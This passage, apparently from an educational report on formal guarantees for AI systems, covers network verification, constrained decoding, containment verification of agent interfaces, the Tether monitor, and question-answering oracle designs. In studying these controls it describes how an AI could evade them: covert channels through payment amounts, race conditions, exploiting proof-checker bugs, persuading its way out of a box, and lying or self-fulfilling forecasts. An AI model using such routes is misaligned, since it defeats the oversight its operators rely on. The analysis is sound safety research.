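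The property most often verified is stability under small changes to the input. Suppose a network correctly assigns an image to class c. The verifier must prove that c still gets the highest score for every image whose colour values each differ from the original by at most ε. Such a proof rules out every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker on a road sign, which can change some colour values by more than ε.

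Making a network more stable also tends to make it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to be provably stable, classified 83.5 per cent of small test photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 of the full colour range for 66.0 per cent of the photographs. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, which are still hard to see, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

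Controllers are often easier to verify because they have few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers. Verifying some of its properties originally took days, but three tools have now settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each. Here are some of the winner's results:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
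|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The competition also included 80 problems about the stability of a drone's controller, and two tools settled all of them. However, these problems represented the drone's physics with a second small network, trained to approximate its motion. The proofs therefore depend on a world model, like the proofs in the previous section.

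The VGG16 result shows that verification can work on large networks, although some of the 18 properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. The last row is more relevant to language models because it covers transformers, the architecture that language models use. These transformers had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them further to make verification possible. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, has about 900,000 times as many parameters.

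Another tool, ACT, answered "proved" for all 200 transformer properties. Those answers may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" could have done equally well. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

These guarantees also depend on the verifier being correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. The winner made one mistake, on a set that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so a proof with a tiny margin might not hold for the program that runs. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that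 a separate program can check.

### Forcing a language model to follow a grammar

A language model writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token. *Constrained decoding* filters the tokens before this choice by setting the probability of every token that would break a given grammar to zero and scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

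Suppose the grammar requires a date written as four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. After "2026-1", only a digit can come next, so the filter masks everything else. Whatever the model's objective, it can't produce a finished output in any other format if the filter works and covers all of its output. But it can still write "2026-19-73", which has the right format but isn't a real date.

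A stricter grammar would exclude impossible months, but it couldn't ensure the correct date. Filters for harmful outputs have the same limit. A filter might block the usual command for deleting files, but an agent with a full set of commands could empty the files instead.

Masking can also make answers worse. Suppose a hospital form asks whether a patient has allergies and accepts only "Yes" or "No". The patient's notes are incomplete, and without a filter the model would write:

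- "No information available" with probability 59.4 per cent;
- "Yes" with probability 40 per cent;
- "No" with probability 0.6 per cent.

With the filter, the model still starts with "No" 60 per cent of the time, because "No" is an allowed answer. The filter then masks "information", so the model has to stop. The form therefore lists the patient as having no allergies 60 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often as it would without the filter.

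An alternative, *rejection sampling*, generates complete answers until one fits the grammar. Here it would take about two and a half attempts on average and return "Yes" 98.5 per cent of the time. That is safer for the patient but still conceals that information is missing. The best solution is to add "Unknown" to the grammar, but someone has to notice the problem first.

### Bounding how often a model breaks a rule

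Anyone who downloads an openly available model can remove its filters, so it is useful to know how likely the model is to break a rule without them. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on this probability for a given prompt. The method needs a program that decides whether a reply breaks the rule, and it works best when nothing the model writes after a violation can undo it.

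One of their examples is a model that writes commands for a computer. The rule forbids deleting files with *rm*, changing permissions with *chmod*, and reading the password file. With invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| Model runs | What the search finds | Probability of obeying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | First token: *ls* 0.70, *cat* 0.15, *rm* 0.10, *chmod* 0.05 | 0 to 0.85 |
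| 2 | After *ls*: stop 0.6, *-la* 0.4 | 0.42 to 0.85 |
| 3 | After *ls -la*: stop 0.9, password file 0.1 | 0.672 to 0.822 |

The first run lowers the upper limit to 0.85, because every reply that starts with *rm* or *chmod* breaks the rule. The second run finds a complete, permitted reply with probability 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42, which becomes the lower limit. The search always continues from the most probable unfinished reply. Suresh and colleagues prove that if each run extends one unfinished reply, no other order resolves all replies above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

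Ordinary sampling can also give sound limits if the tester adds up the exact probabilities of the different replies. But it wastes effort, because a repeated reply adds nothing to the total. On short mathematical problems, with up to 100 model runs each, BEAVER limited the average probability that Qwen3-4B answers correctly to between 34.3 and 35.6 per cent, while sampling limited it to between 34.1 and 43.3 per cent.

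Later experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, with 300 prompts for each task and replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. The prompts included instructions designed to make the models misbehave, so the results don't describe normal use. For toxicity, the average limits were:

| Model | Non-toxic replies, BEAVER | Non-toxic replies, sampling |
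|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68–91% | 65–100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3–32% | 2–95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–39% | 0–98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57–79% | 55–100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2–24% | 1–97% |

BEAVER's limits are much tighter than those from sampling, but they are wider for toxicity than for mathematics. They are still tight enough to prove that several of these models are easily prompted into toxic replies. For the three worst models, BEAVER proved that, for at least 262 of the 300 prompts, more than a tenth of replies would be toxic. Checking each prompt took about two minutes.

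The method also exposed a weakness in judging a model by its written reasoning. The researchers sampled reasoning from two models and calculated limits for the answers that would follow. Among the samples whose drafted code passed the security check, the final answer had more than a one in ten chance of failing it in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

BEAVER's limits apply only to single replies drawn from the model's unmodified probabilities. A system that generates many replies and keeps the highest-scoring one can break the rule far more often, as in the earlier example of a million outputs.

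### Why nobody has proved a frontier model harmless

The competition's tools cover every input in a small region, with one output for each, while BEAVER covers the probable outputs for a single input. BEAVER can handle a model with 70 billion parameters because it only has to run the model, without analysing its calculations. To prove that a frontier model is harmless, researchers would have to cover every possible reply to every possible prompt, including replies thousands of tokens long. Even for sequences of 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ possibilities.

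Proving that a network's outputs are harmless requires a definition of harm, which even unlimited computing power wouldn't provide. BEAVER's toxicity rule relies on Detoxify, a neural network that scores text, and counts a reply as toxic if the score reaches 0.5. The proven limits therefore apply to Detoxify's scores, and an insult that scores below 0.5 counts as harmless. Suresh and colleagues correctly point out that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same checkers, but people expect more from a proof than from a benchmark. A rule about single replies also misses harm that someone assembles from several innocent-looking answers.

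One set of problems in the competition comes closer to verifying meaning. Its designers took sentences such as medical questions, generated many variations of each, and used a language model to turn every variation into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those points and asked whether a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere inside it. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it. Moon and Varshney instead verify the software around a model, but their guarantee excludes properties of content such as truthfulness.

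*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, but expects that further work may help. Suresh and colleagues argue that exact verification of language models is already "possible and practical". They are right about short replies to a given prompt, when a program can check whether a reply obeys the rule being verified. This is progress towards such assurances, but it doesn't contradict the Consensus, which is about the behaviour of whole systems.

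Song and colleagues also suggest extracting some of what the network has learned into ordinary code and verifying that code instead of the network. They compare this to a physicist who can write a program for a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not for how she recognises her mother. Deciding whether text will help someone do harm is probably more like recognising a face, and so hard to turn into code.

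## Restricting an agent to a verified set of actions

An AI's output has no effect until a person reads it or other software acts on it. When a language model outputs a request to delete a file, a separate program reads that text and deletes the file. That program can be short, conventional code, so engineers can verify it even though they can't verify the model. If the program carries out only acceptable actions, a harmful request does nothing.

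### Shielding a learning system

Restricting an agent to verified actions is an older idea than language-model agents. A system trained by reinforcement learning may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a *shield*, a program that either removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

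It isn't enough to block actions that cause immediate harm, because a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield therefore allows an action only if a safe way to continue will exist whatever happens next. To work this out, engineers start with all the states that break no rule. They remove every state where each available action could lead outside the set, and repeat this with the smaller set until there is nothing left to remove. If W is the set that remains, then

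the shield allows action *a* ⇔ every state that could follow *a* is in W.

Every state in W has at least one allowed action, so a system that starts in W can stay there forever.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres while nobody is using water, 6 litres could flow in before it can close, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again. Within these limits, the learner can look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

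The guarantee holds from the start of training, however the learner works, but it depends on an accurate model of the tank. If a pipe bursts and 5 litres per second flow out, the tank will run dry whatever the shield does. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system can break a rule only after the environment has done something the model excludes. The shield must also stay on after training, because a learner that was never exposed to the consequences of unsafe actions may still choose them.

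*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this for simulated grid worlds. The software generates a model of the world and computes the shield once, before training starts. It can also account for an opponent who always makes the worst move for the learner. This works because the simulator's code defines everything that can happen. Nobody has a comparable model for an agent that pays bills or edits files, but engineers can still prove limits on the agent's actions.

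### A payment limit that holds for any AI

Suppose an AI agent pays a small firm's bills. Its *action interface*, the fixed list of action types through which it may affect anything outside itself, is:

- Read(file)
- Pay(amount, payee)
- Stop

The owner wants the agent to pay out at most £100 a day. Moon and Varshney call their method for proving such limits *containment verification*.

The method first replaces the AI with a *havoc oracle*. In the code that the verifier checks, the function that returns the AI's next action has no body, so the verifier must allow for any value of the right type, such as "pay £5 to the electricity company" or "pay £1 million to a stranger". The proof must therefore hold for every action the AI could choose.

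Next, engineers write an abstract policy and prove that it is safe. Let *s* be the total paid so far today. The policy makes a payment only if s + amount ≤ 100, and otherwise does nothing. Amounts must be positive. The proof that *s* never exceeds 100 uses induction over the agent's actions:

- At the start of the day, s = 0.
- Suppose s ≤ 100 before some action. Read, Stop and a refused payment leave *s* unchanged. If the policy makes a payment, the new total is s + amount, which the policy has just checked is at most 100.

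So s ≤ 100 after any number of actions. The argument doesn't depend on the AI's goals or intelligence. In the earlier example of a filter that permitted a million outputs, searching harder made the system more likely to find one of the ten harmful ones. Here, searching harder makes no difference, because no sequence of actions breaks the limit.

Payment amounts must be positive. Otherwise, the agent could pay £100, submit a payment of −£100 to bring *s* back to zero, and then pay another £100. If the bank ignores negative payments, £200 would have left the account. The proof that *s* ≤ 100 would still be valid, but *s* would no longer equal the amount paid.

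In the last step, engineers prove that the real software *refines* the policy, meaning that everything the software does corresponds to something the policy permits. The software is more complicated than the policy, and might keep a database of payments and send orders to a bank. In this case, the engineers would show that *s* always equals the sum of today's payments in the database. If a programmer had forgotten to check the limit for repeat payments, the software could take a step that the policy doesn't permit, and the proof would fail.

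### The general theorem

Moon and Varshney prove that this method works for any policy of a suitable kind. In state *s*, an action *a* leads to a new state s′ and produces a *boundary event* e, which describes the effect on the outside, if any. Let Π(s, a, e, s′) mean that the step obeys the policy. The theorem uses two versions of Π, one for the abstract model (Π_M) and one for the implementation (Π_I). It assumes that:

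- the model obeys Π_M at every step, for every possible sequence of actions;
- the model and the implementation start in matching states;
- from matching states, whenever the implementation takes a step, the model can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state;
- if the model's step obeys Π_M, the matching step of the implementation obeys Π_I.

Then, for every AI and every step i = 0, 1, 2, …,

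Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁).

The proof covers any AI and any run of the implementation. The model and the implementation start in matching states, so the model can match the first step. Their states still match afterwards, so the model can match the next step, and so on. This gives a run of the model with exactly the actions that the AI chose. Every step of that run obeys Π_M, because the model is safe for all sequences of actions. Every step of the real run therefore obeys Π_I.

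The theorem covers events inside the software. Extending it to the outside world requires *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through its action interface. Each event must also correctly describe the real effect. For example, if the bank's confirmation gets lost and a network program automatically resends the order, the payee may receive £200 while the database shows a single payment of £100.

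### Verifying PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a minimalist framework for building language-model agents. Its main loop takes each action from the AI and runs the matching part of the program. The verified interface has four action types. They proved that the agent reads files only inside a chosen folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a set number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then used Dafny to translate the verified code into Python.

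Claude models did most of the work in a seven-phase pipeline. It maps the possible paths through the agent's program, defines the interface, writes a specification and proof for each path, tests them, and runs the verifier. If verification fails, the pipeline classifies the failure and tries to repair the proof.

A language model that can read the code may write a specification that describes what the code already does. To prevent this, the pipeline hides the code while the model writes the safety property. Two further tests check that Dafny rejects sabotaged versions of the proof, one with its main content removed and one with a plausible mistake added. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two small agents, and everything passed. Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds per path, but each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million language-model tokens.

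One specification that passed did not restrict the agent's most important action, which was looking up documents. The agent was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template for the safety property had a list of tools used and no list of documents read. When Moon and Varshney let Claude see the code, for comparison, it left the list of tools empty, so the property "every tool on the list is approved" was true whatever the agent read. When they hid the code, Claude used the list of tools to represent the documents, so the property did restrict them.

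Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each list in the property can contain at least one item. This check would have caught the empty list, but it wouldn't catch a rule that restricts the wrong thing. They haven't yet tried the method on a large framework with dozens of action types.

### Harm within the limit

The £100 limit doesn't stop the agent from paying £100 to the wrong payee every day, which adds up to £36,500 a year. If the owner adds a list of approved payees, the agent can still pay a supplier who is owed nothing, or fail to pay the fire insurance. It can also pay £100 just before midnight and another £100 just after. The owner could prevent this by limiting payments over any 24 hours, but that property needs its own proof.

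The agent can also use payments to send messages. Suppose it has read a password, and one of the payees is working with it. Five payments of up to £20 each, in whole pence, give it 2,000⁵ possible combinations of amounts, which is more than the 94⁸ eight-character passwords that a standard keyboard can produce. The agent could therefore send any such password in one day without exceeding the limit.

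*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) explains why monitors of this kind can't prevent such leaks. A monitor has to treat two actions the same way if they are identical in everything it checks. For example, if it checks only the address and size of a message, it can't allow a message containing a meeting time and block an equally long one containing a stolen password. It also can't distinguish a helpful agent from a malicious one if both request exactly the same action.

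A capable optimiser with harmful aims will look for the most harmful action that the rules permit. The best protection is to permit few actions and make each one as specific as possible. Moon and Varshney accept that the guarantee becomes weaker as the interface becomes broader. Proving that the agent uses only approved action types achieves very little if one of those types is "run any command".

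### Is the guarantee independent of alignment?

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantees as "independent of alignment". This is true for modelled effects, provided effect exclusivity holds. The theorem covers every sequence of actions, so the guarantees hold whether the AI is deceptive or helpful.

Moon and Varshney also argue that the remaining condition, that the formal description matches the running software, doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true in the sense that a more capable AI doesn't invalidate the theorem or add bugs to the software, but it is more likely to find the bugs already there. They mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that let ordinary programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

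The formal description also leaves out timing, hardware and concurrency (several things happening at once). Suppose the agent sends two requests to pay £60 at the same moment. If the software checks both before recording either, it finds a total of zero each time and approves both payments, so £120 leaves the account. The induction above doesn't cover this, because it assumes the software finishes one action before it starts the next. An agent that understood the software could cause the problem on purpose.

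In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems, although their operators had assumed the agents were isolated. Effect exclusivity is a similar assumption. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a safety proof covers a deployed system only if the system can do nothing that the model used in the proof can't, and that this is an empirical claim. Engineers can gather evidence for it by testing and attacking the system, but they can't derive it from the proof. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a *sandbox*, which separately limits what the agent's whole process can do on the computer.

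### Recognising what a command does

A single computer command can run a script that does almost anything, so its effect is less obvious than a payment's. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) deals with this by trying out each command before it takes effect. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, records which files the command uses, and holds back its network requests. It then works out which of eleven abstract actions the command performed, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits all of them, Tether keeps the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

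Tether also tracks where data go. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and tries to upload it again. The command is the same both times, but Tether blocks the second upload because the report now counts as confidential. When a program reads one file and then writes to another, Tether assumes that the second may contain data from the first. This assumption catches indirect leaks, but it can also block harmless work. For example, an agent that searches every file for a word counts as having read all the confidential ones.

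Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy in Lean, for sequences of actions of any length. One is that secret data never leave the local network. The proofs start from the abstract actions, so the guarantees hold only if Tether recognises those actions correctly. When the researchers told an AI agent to get past an early version, 40 per cent of its attacks succeeded. This and other tests exposed gaps that no proof about the policy could have revealed, such as missing support for files with more than one name. After the researchers fixed these gaps, the success rate fell to zero.

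They also replayed recorded runs of AI agents from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% of 344 | 4.7% of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours Tether, because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy using recorded runs from the benchmarks, so it might do less well on new tasks. Tether can't yet follow data through databases or background programs, although it can block their use. The researchers found that 28.2 per cent of runs on one benchmark and 22.1 per cent on the other required a judgement about content, for example to spot a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. They conclude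 that no formal monitor can handle these cases.

### Who writes the rules?

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of improving AI security, with help from more than 20 experts and leaders. Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third in importance, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

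Sometimes people can write the rules by hand. David and colleagues give the example of a firm that uses an AI agent to test its websites for weaknesses. The agent may visit only the firm's own sites, make at most 10,000 requests, and send reports only to the firm's dashboard. If one of the sites redirects the agent to another company's site, the monitor blocks the agent from following the redirect. The proof that the agent stays within 10,000 requests works like the proof of the £100 limit. A limit on requests per minute would need an extension that David and colleagues haven't proved.

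Enforcing even these rules takes care. An address that appears to belong to the firm may lead to a computer run by someone else, so engineers have to translate "the firm's own sites" into exact network addresses and keep the list up to date. The monitor must also check requests before they are encrypted, because afterwards it can't distinguish reading a page from submitting a form. David and colleagues provide the theory and the Lean proofs, but not a working monitor.

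*PerMIT* (2026) covers agents that keep a memory between tasks. Its Lean proofs establish an integrity guarantee for the actions of a single-user agent, but its results on probabilities and on sharing between users are not machine-checked. The paper also states that the proofs don't certify that the formal model matches the software people run.

Most organisations have written their rules in ordinary language, and agents often break them. In tests reported in *NOMOS* (2026), 36.8 per cent of the actions that changed something broke a rule when an unprotected language model with 26 billion parameters took them, even on a lenient reading of the policy. NOMOS turns written policies into checks that are verified before the agent runs. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate instructions and policy documents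 into Cedar, a language for access rules. On a medical benchmark, the translated rules covered much more of the original policy than earlier hand-written ones.

The translation is the weak point of this approach. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates both the policy code and the formal constraints the code must satisfy, then proves that they agree. Suppose an owner writes "payments over £50 need approval", meaning £50 in total per day. If the language model translates this as a limit of £50 per payment, the code and the constraints may contain the same mistake. The proof would then succeed, and the agent could make any number of £50 payments without approval.

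*ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to draft rules and a solver to check them for gaps and conflicts. The solver can find, for example, that no rule covers payments to a new supplier. But the guarantee also depends on a language model that sorts the details of each situation into fixed categories, such as whether the agent's information comes from a trusted source. If an attacker causes that model to choose the wrong category, the system can apply the rules correctly and still allow a harmful action.

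| Work | What it proves | What it trusts besides the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Every modelled effect obeys the policy | The policy, and that no effect bypasses the interface |
| Sistla and colleagues | Seven properties of all permitted sequences of abstract actions | The operating system, and the software that records and recognises actions |
| David and colleagues | Every effect the monitor permits obeys the rules | That the monitor receives a correct description of every effect |
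| *PerMIT* | Integrity of a single-user agent's actions | That the model matches the running software |
| *VeriGuard* | The policy code satisfies the formal constraints | The generated constraints |
| *ActGov* | The solver finds no gaps or conflicts in the rules | A language model's sorting of each situation |

The verifiers need scrutiny too. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* reports that, after the two soundness bugs of July 2026, a later version of Lean fixed three more that OpenAI had reported after testing with AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of these three to prove a contradiction in two different ways, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. An honest developer is unlikely to write a proof that accidentally depends on such a bug. The risk is greater when a language model writes the proof, because a model under pressure to get a policy accepted may look for such bugs.

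## Restricting an AI to answering questions

An agent that pays bills must be able to move money, so even a verified interface leaves it some way to do harm. A designer could restrict an AI further by allowing it only to answer questions. Such a *question-answering AI*, or *oracle*, has no tools, accounts or network connection. People type in questions and decide what to do with the answers.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed AI systems that only answer questions, called oracles, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, concludes that oracles are safer than AI systems that act freely, but not very safe.

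### Why an oracle might be safer

An oracle in a sealed room can't build anything, so it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to follow their own values, but they could all accept an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. The companion paper argues that this makes a safe oracle far easier to specify, because a full description of anyone's values would be very long.

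That agreement doesn't cover who may ask which questions. An accurate answer about how to defend a computer network may also help someone attack it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that access to an oracle is a powerful resource, and that someone has to choose whom the oracle serves.

One way for developers to check an oracle is to pick a random sample of the answers it has already given and work out the correct answers independently. But if the oracle tells one deliberate lie in 100,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. This check also works only for questions that people could have answered themselves, given enough time.

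Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. If the question has a million possible wrong answers, oracles that lie will rarely pick the same one. This protection is much weaker for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree.

The main risk discussed in the companion paper is persuasion. In informal experiments, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded three of five people to let him out, although they would have earned money by refusing. Five games are weak evidence, but a highly capable AI could be much more persuasive than he was. An oracle could also supply technology with hidden flaws, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

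### When a list of permitted answers is enough

Designers might hope to prevent all this by limiting what the oracle can say. If O is the set of possible answers and S is the set of situations where people may use them, the limit is enough by itself when

for every answer *o* in O and every situation *s* in S, the effect of *o* in *s* is acceptable.

Suppose an AI chooses which of a building's three lifts responds to each call. Engineers have checked that sending any of the three is acceptable whenever the lifts are in service, and a separate switch takes them out of service during a fire. Whatever its objective, the AI can do nothing worse than send the slowest lift every time.

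Checking an AI's answers isn't enough without considering the situations in which it gives them. Even the word "yes" can kill people if it is a false answer to "Is this drug safe?"

| Answer | If the drug is safe | If the drug is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Patients get a good treatment | Patients take a poison |
| "No" | Patients miss a good treatment | Patients avoid a poison |

When an AI is asked whether a drug is safe, a wrong answer either way has an unacceptable effect. To check the answer, somebody must already know whether the drug is safe, which makes the question unnecessary.

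The same example shows why an oracle's usefulness and its influence tend to rise together. An answer is useful only if it changes what people do, and a false answer can change that too. Suppose half of new drugs are safe. Approving a safe one saves 1,000 lives, approving a dangerous one kills 1,000 people, and rejecting a drug changes nothing. Without other information, approving a drug saves no more lives on average than rejecting it. If the regulator follows a truthful oracle, each question saves 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 lives on average. If the oracle always lies, following it causes 500 deaths per question on average. A regulator who ignores the oracle avoids those deaths but also gives up the lives a truthful oracle would save.

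People can weaken this link when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. Suppose there are a million candidate drugs and only enough money to put one through a trial, and the oracle chooses which one. If the drug fails, the trial has wasted money but kept the drug from the public. However, the trial protects the public only from harms it can detect. If some of the million drugs would pass the trial and harm patients ten years later, a hostile oracle would choose one of those.

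### What a limit on bits limits

An answer chosen from a set of *k* possibilities carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. The limit applies to each answer, so the total grows with the number of questions:

| Permitted answers | *k* | Bits per answer | Possible sequences of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | 2 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Yes, no, undetermined | 3 | 1.58 | about 3.5 billion |
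| Three digits of a probability | 1,000 | 9.97 | 10⁶⁰ |

Twenty yes/no answers are enough to select any one of 1,048,576 plans. If people number the plans in binary, each answer supplies one digit. An oracle can therefore select a harmful plan even if it is the only harmful one on the list. Quantilisation has the same problem when an AI writes a message one bit at a time.

Limiting an oracle's answer to 20 bits prevents it from transmitting the design of an unknown machine, unless the people asking already have a list that contains the design. But a bit limit restricts how many outcomes the oracle can choose between, not how bad they are. A false "yes" to the question "Has the enemy launched its missiles?" takes only one bit and could start a war. Naming one of a million drugs for a trial takes about 20 bits and could do far less damage.

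Limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" should still make it take much longer to manipulate anyone, according to the companion paper. The paper also suggests resetting the oracle after every run, which makes long-term plans harder. Neither measure stops the oracle from steering people through the content of its answers.

### Scoring one short answer at a time

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) adds rules about what the oracle gets rewarded for. It makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one possible output would lead people to release the oracle, and that being released would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that could say anything would therefore choose that output.

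Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can't choose it, because it must pick from a fixed list of answers that people have judged safe. After each answer, people see what happens and give a reward. Suppose the question is which of five companies' shares will do best over the next week. With |L| for the length of the list and r(o) for the rank of the chosen company, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

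Choosing the best company earns 1, the second-best 0.75, and the worst 0.

The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it also maximized later rewards, it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose developers trust messages of up to 5 bits and want a 10-bit answer. They could get half from each of two oracles, but they have checked only 32 possible messages for each half, and the halves can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways. If both oracles predict a reward from the same dangerous combination, each has an incentive to supply its part. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying the first half, then rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. When nobody can verify half an answer, they advise against splitting the question.

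Another difficulty is that readers' reactions can make an answer correct. Suppose share A would rise by 8 per cent and share B by 7 per cent if the oracle said nothing, and that investors' reactions add 2 percentage points to whichever share it names. Naming B would make it rise by 9 per cent and beat A, while naming A would keep A ahead. Either answer earns the full reward, so the oracle determines the winner instead of predicting it. If B would have risen by only 5 per cent, naming it would bring it to 7, still below A. Armstrong and O'Rourke call questions like this second one *top answer preserving*, because the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. They recommend asking only these questions or ones whose answers readers' reactions can't affect.

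The design can also handle questions whose answers are hard to check. To choose a research project, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this judgement to be entirely subjective. That makes the design more flexible, but it also rewards the oracle for choosing projects that merely impress the judges, who have the same weakness as the flawed checkers in the reward-hacking experiments.

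The list is meant to prevent release regardless of the oracle's goals, and the reward is meant to make the answers true. If the oracle has some other goal, it can still answer "yes" about a dangerous drug.

### Forecasting as if nobody will read the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* may give answers of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. After it answers, a random device occasionally triggers an *erasure*. An automatic system then hides the answer and scores it against the true value once that is known. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer.

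Let F be the quantity to forecast, such as a company's profit, and *o* the oracle's answer. Let I_E be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the best forecast is the true average of F. A simple one is S = −(F − o)². Its expected value is

−(variance of F) − (average of F − o)²,

which is highest when *o* equals the average. Because I_E removes every case where people read the answer, the relevant average is the one for a world where nobody does. The expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score after one. Making erasures rarer therefore shrinks all rewards equally and doesn't change which answer is best.

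Forecasts of prices and profits show the difference, because they can make themselves true. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a company would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast. If people read a forecast *o*, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*.

An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts looks for a number that will still be correct once it is announced. If publishing a forecast *o* leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6*o*, solving *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o* gives a forecast of 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, but publishing that number raises the profit to 7.8, so the forecast turns out to be wrong.

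Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies of this kind, giving it feedback only after erasures. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts but not when people did. This is the intended result, but readers have to remember that each forecast predicts what would happen if nobody saw it. In this example, every company would earn 30 per cent more than its published forecast.

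A counterfactual oracle is more valuable when a forecast could cause the harm it predicts. If people withdraw their money after reading that a bank will fail, and leave it there after reading that the bank will survive, either forecast would prove accurate once published. An oracle scored on its published forecasts could choose either one, so its other aims could decide whether the bank fails. A counterfactual oracle instead has to predict what would have happened without a forecast.

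Warnings, by contrast, can stop the events they predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want the predictions to help them prevent those outcomes. Suppose an oracle warns that a dam will burst, and engineers repair it. A rule that rewards accurate published forecasts would penalise this warning because the dam did not burst, whereas the counterfactual oracle is scored only in cases where nobody received the warning.

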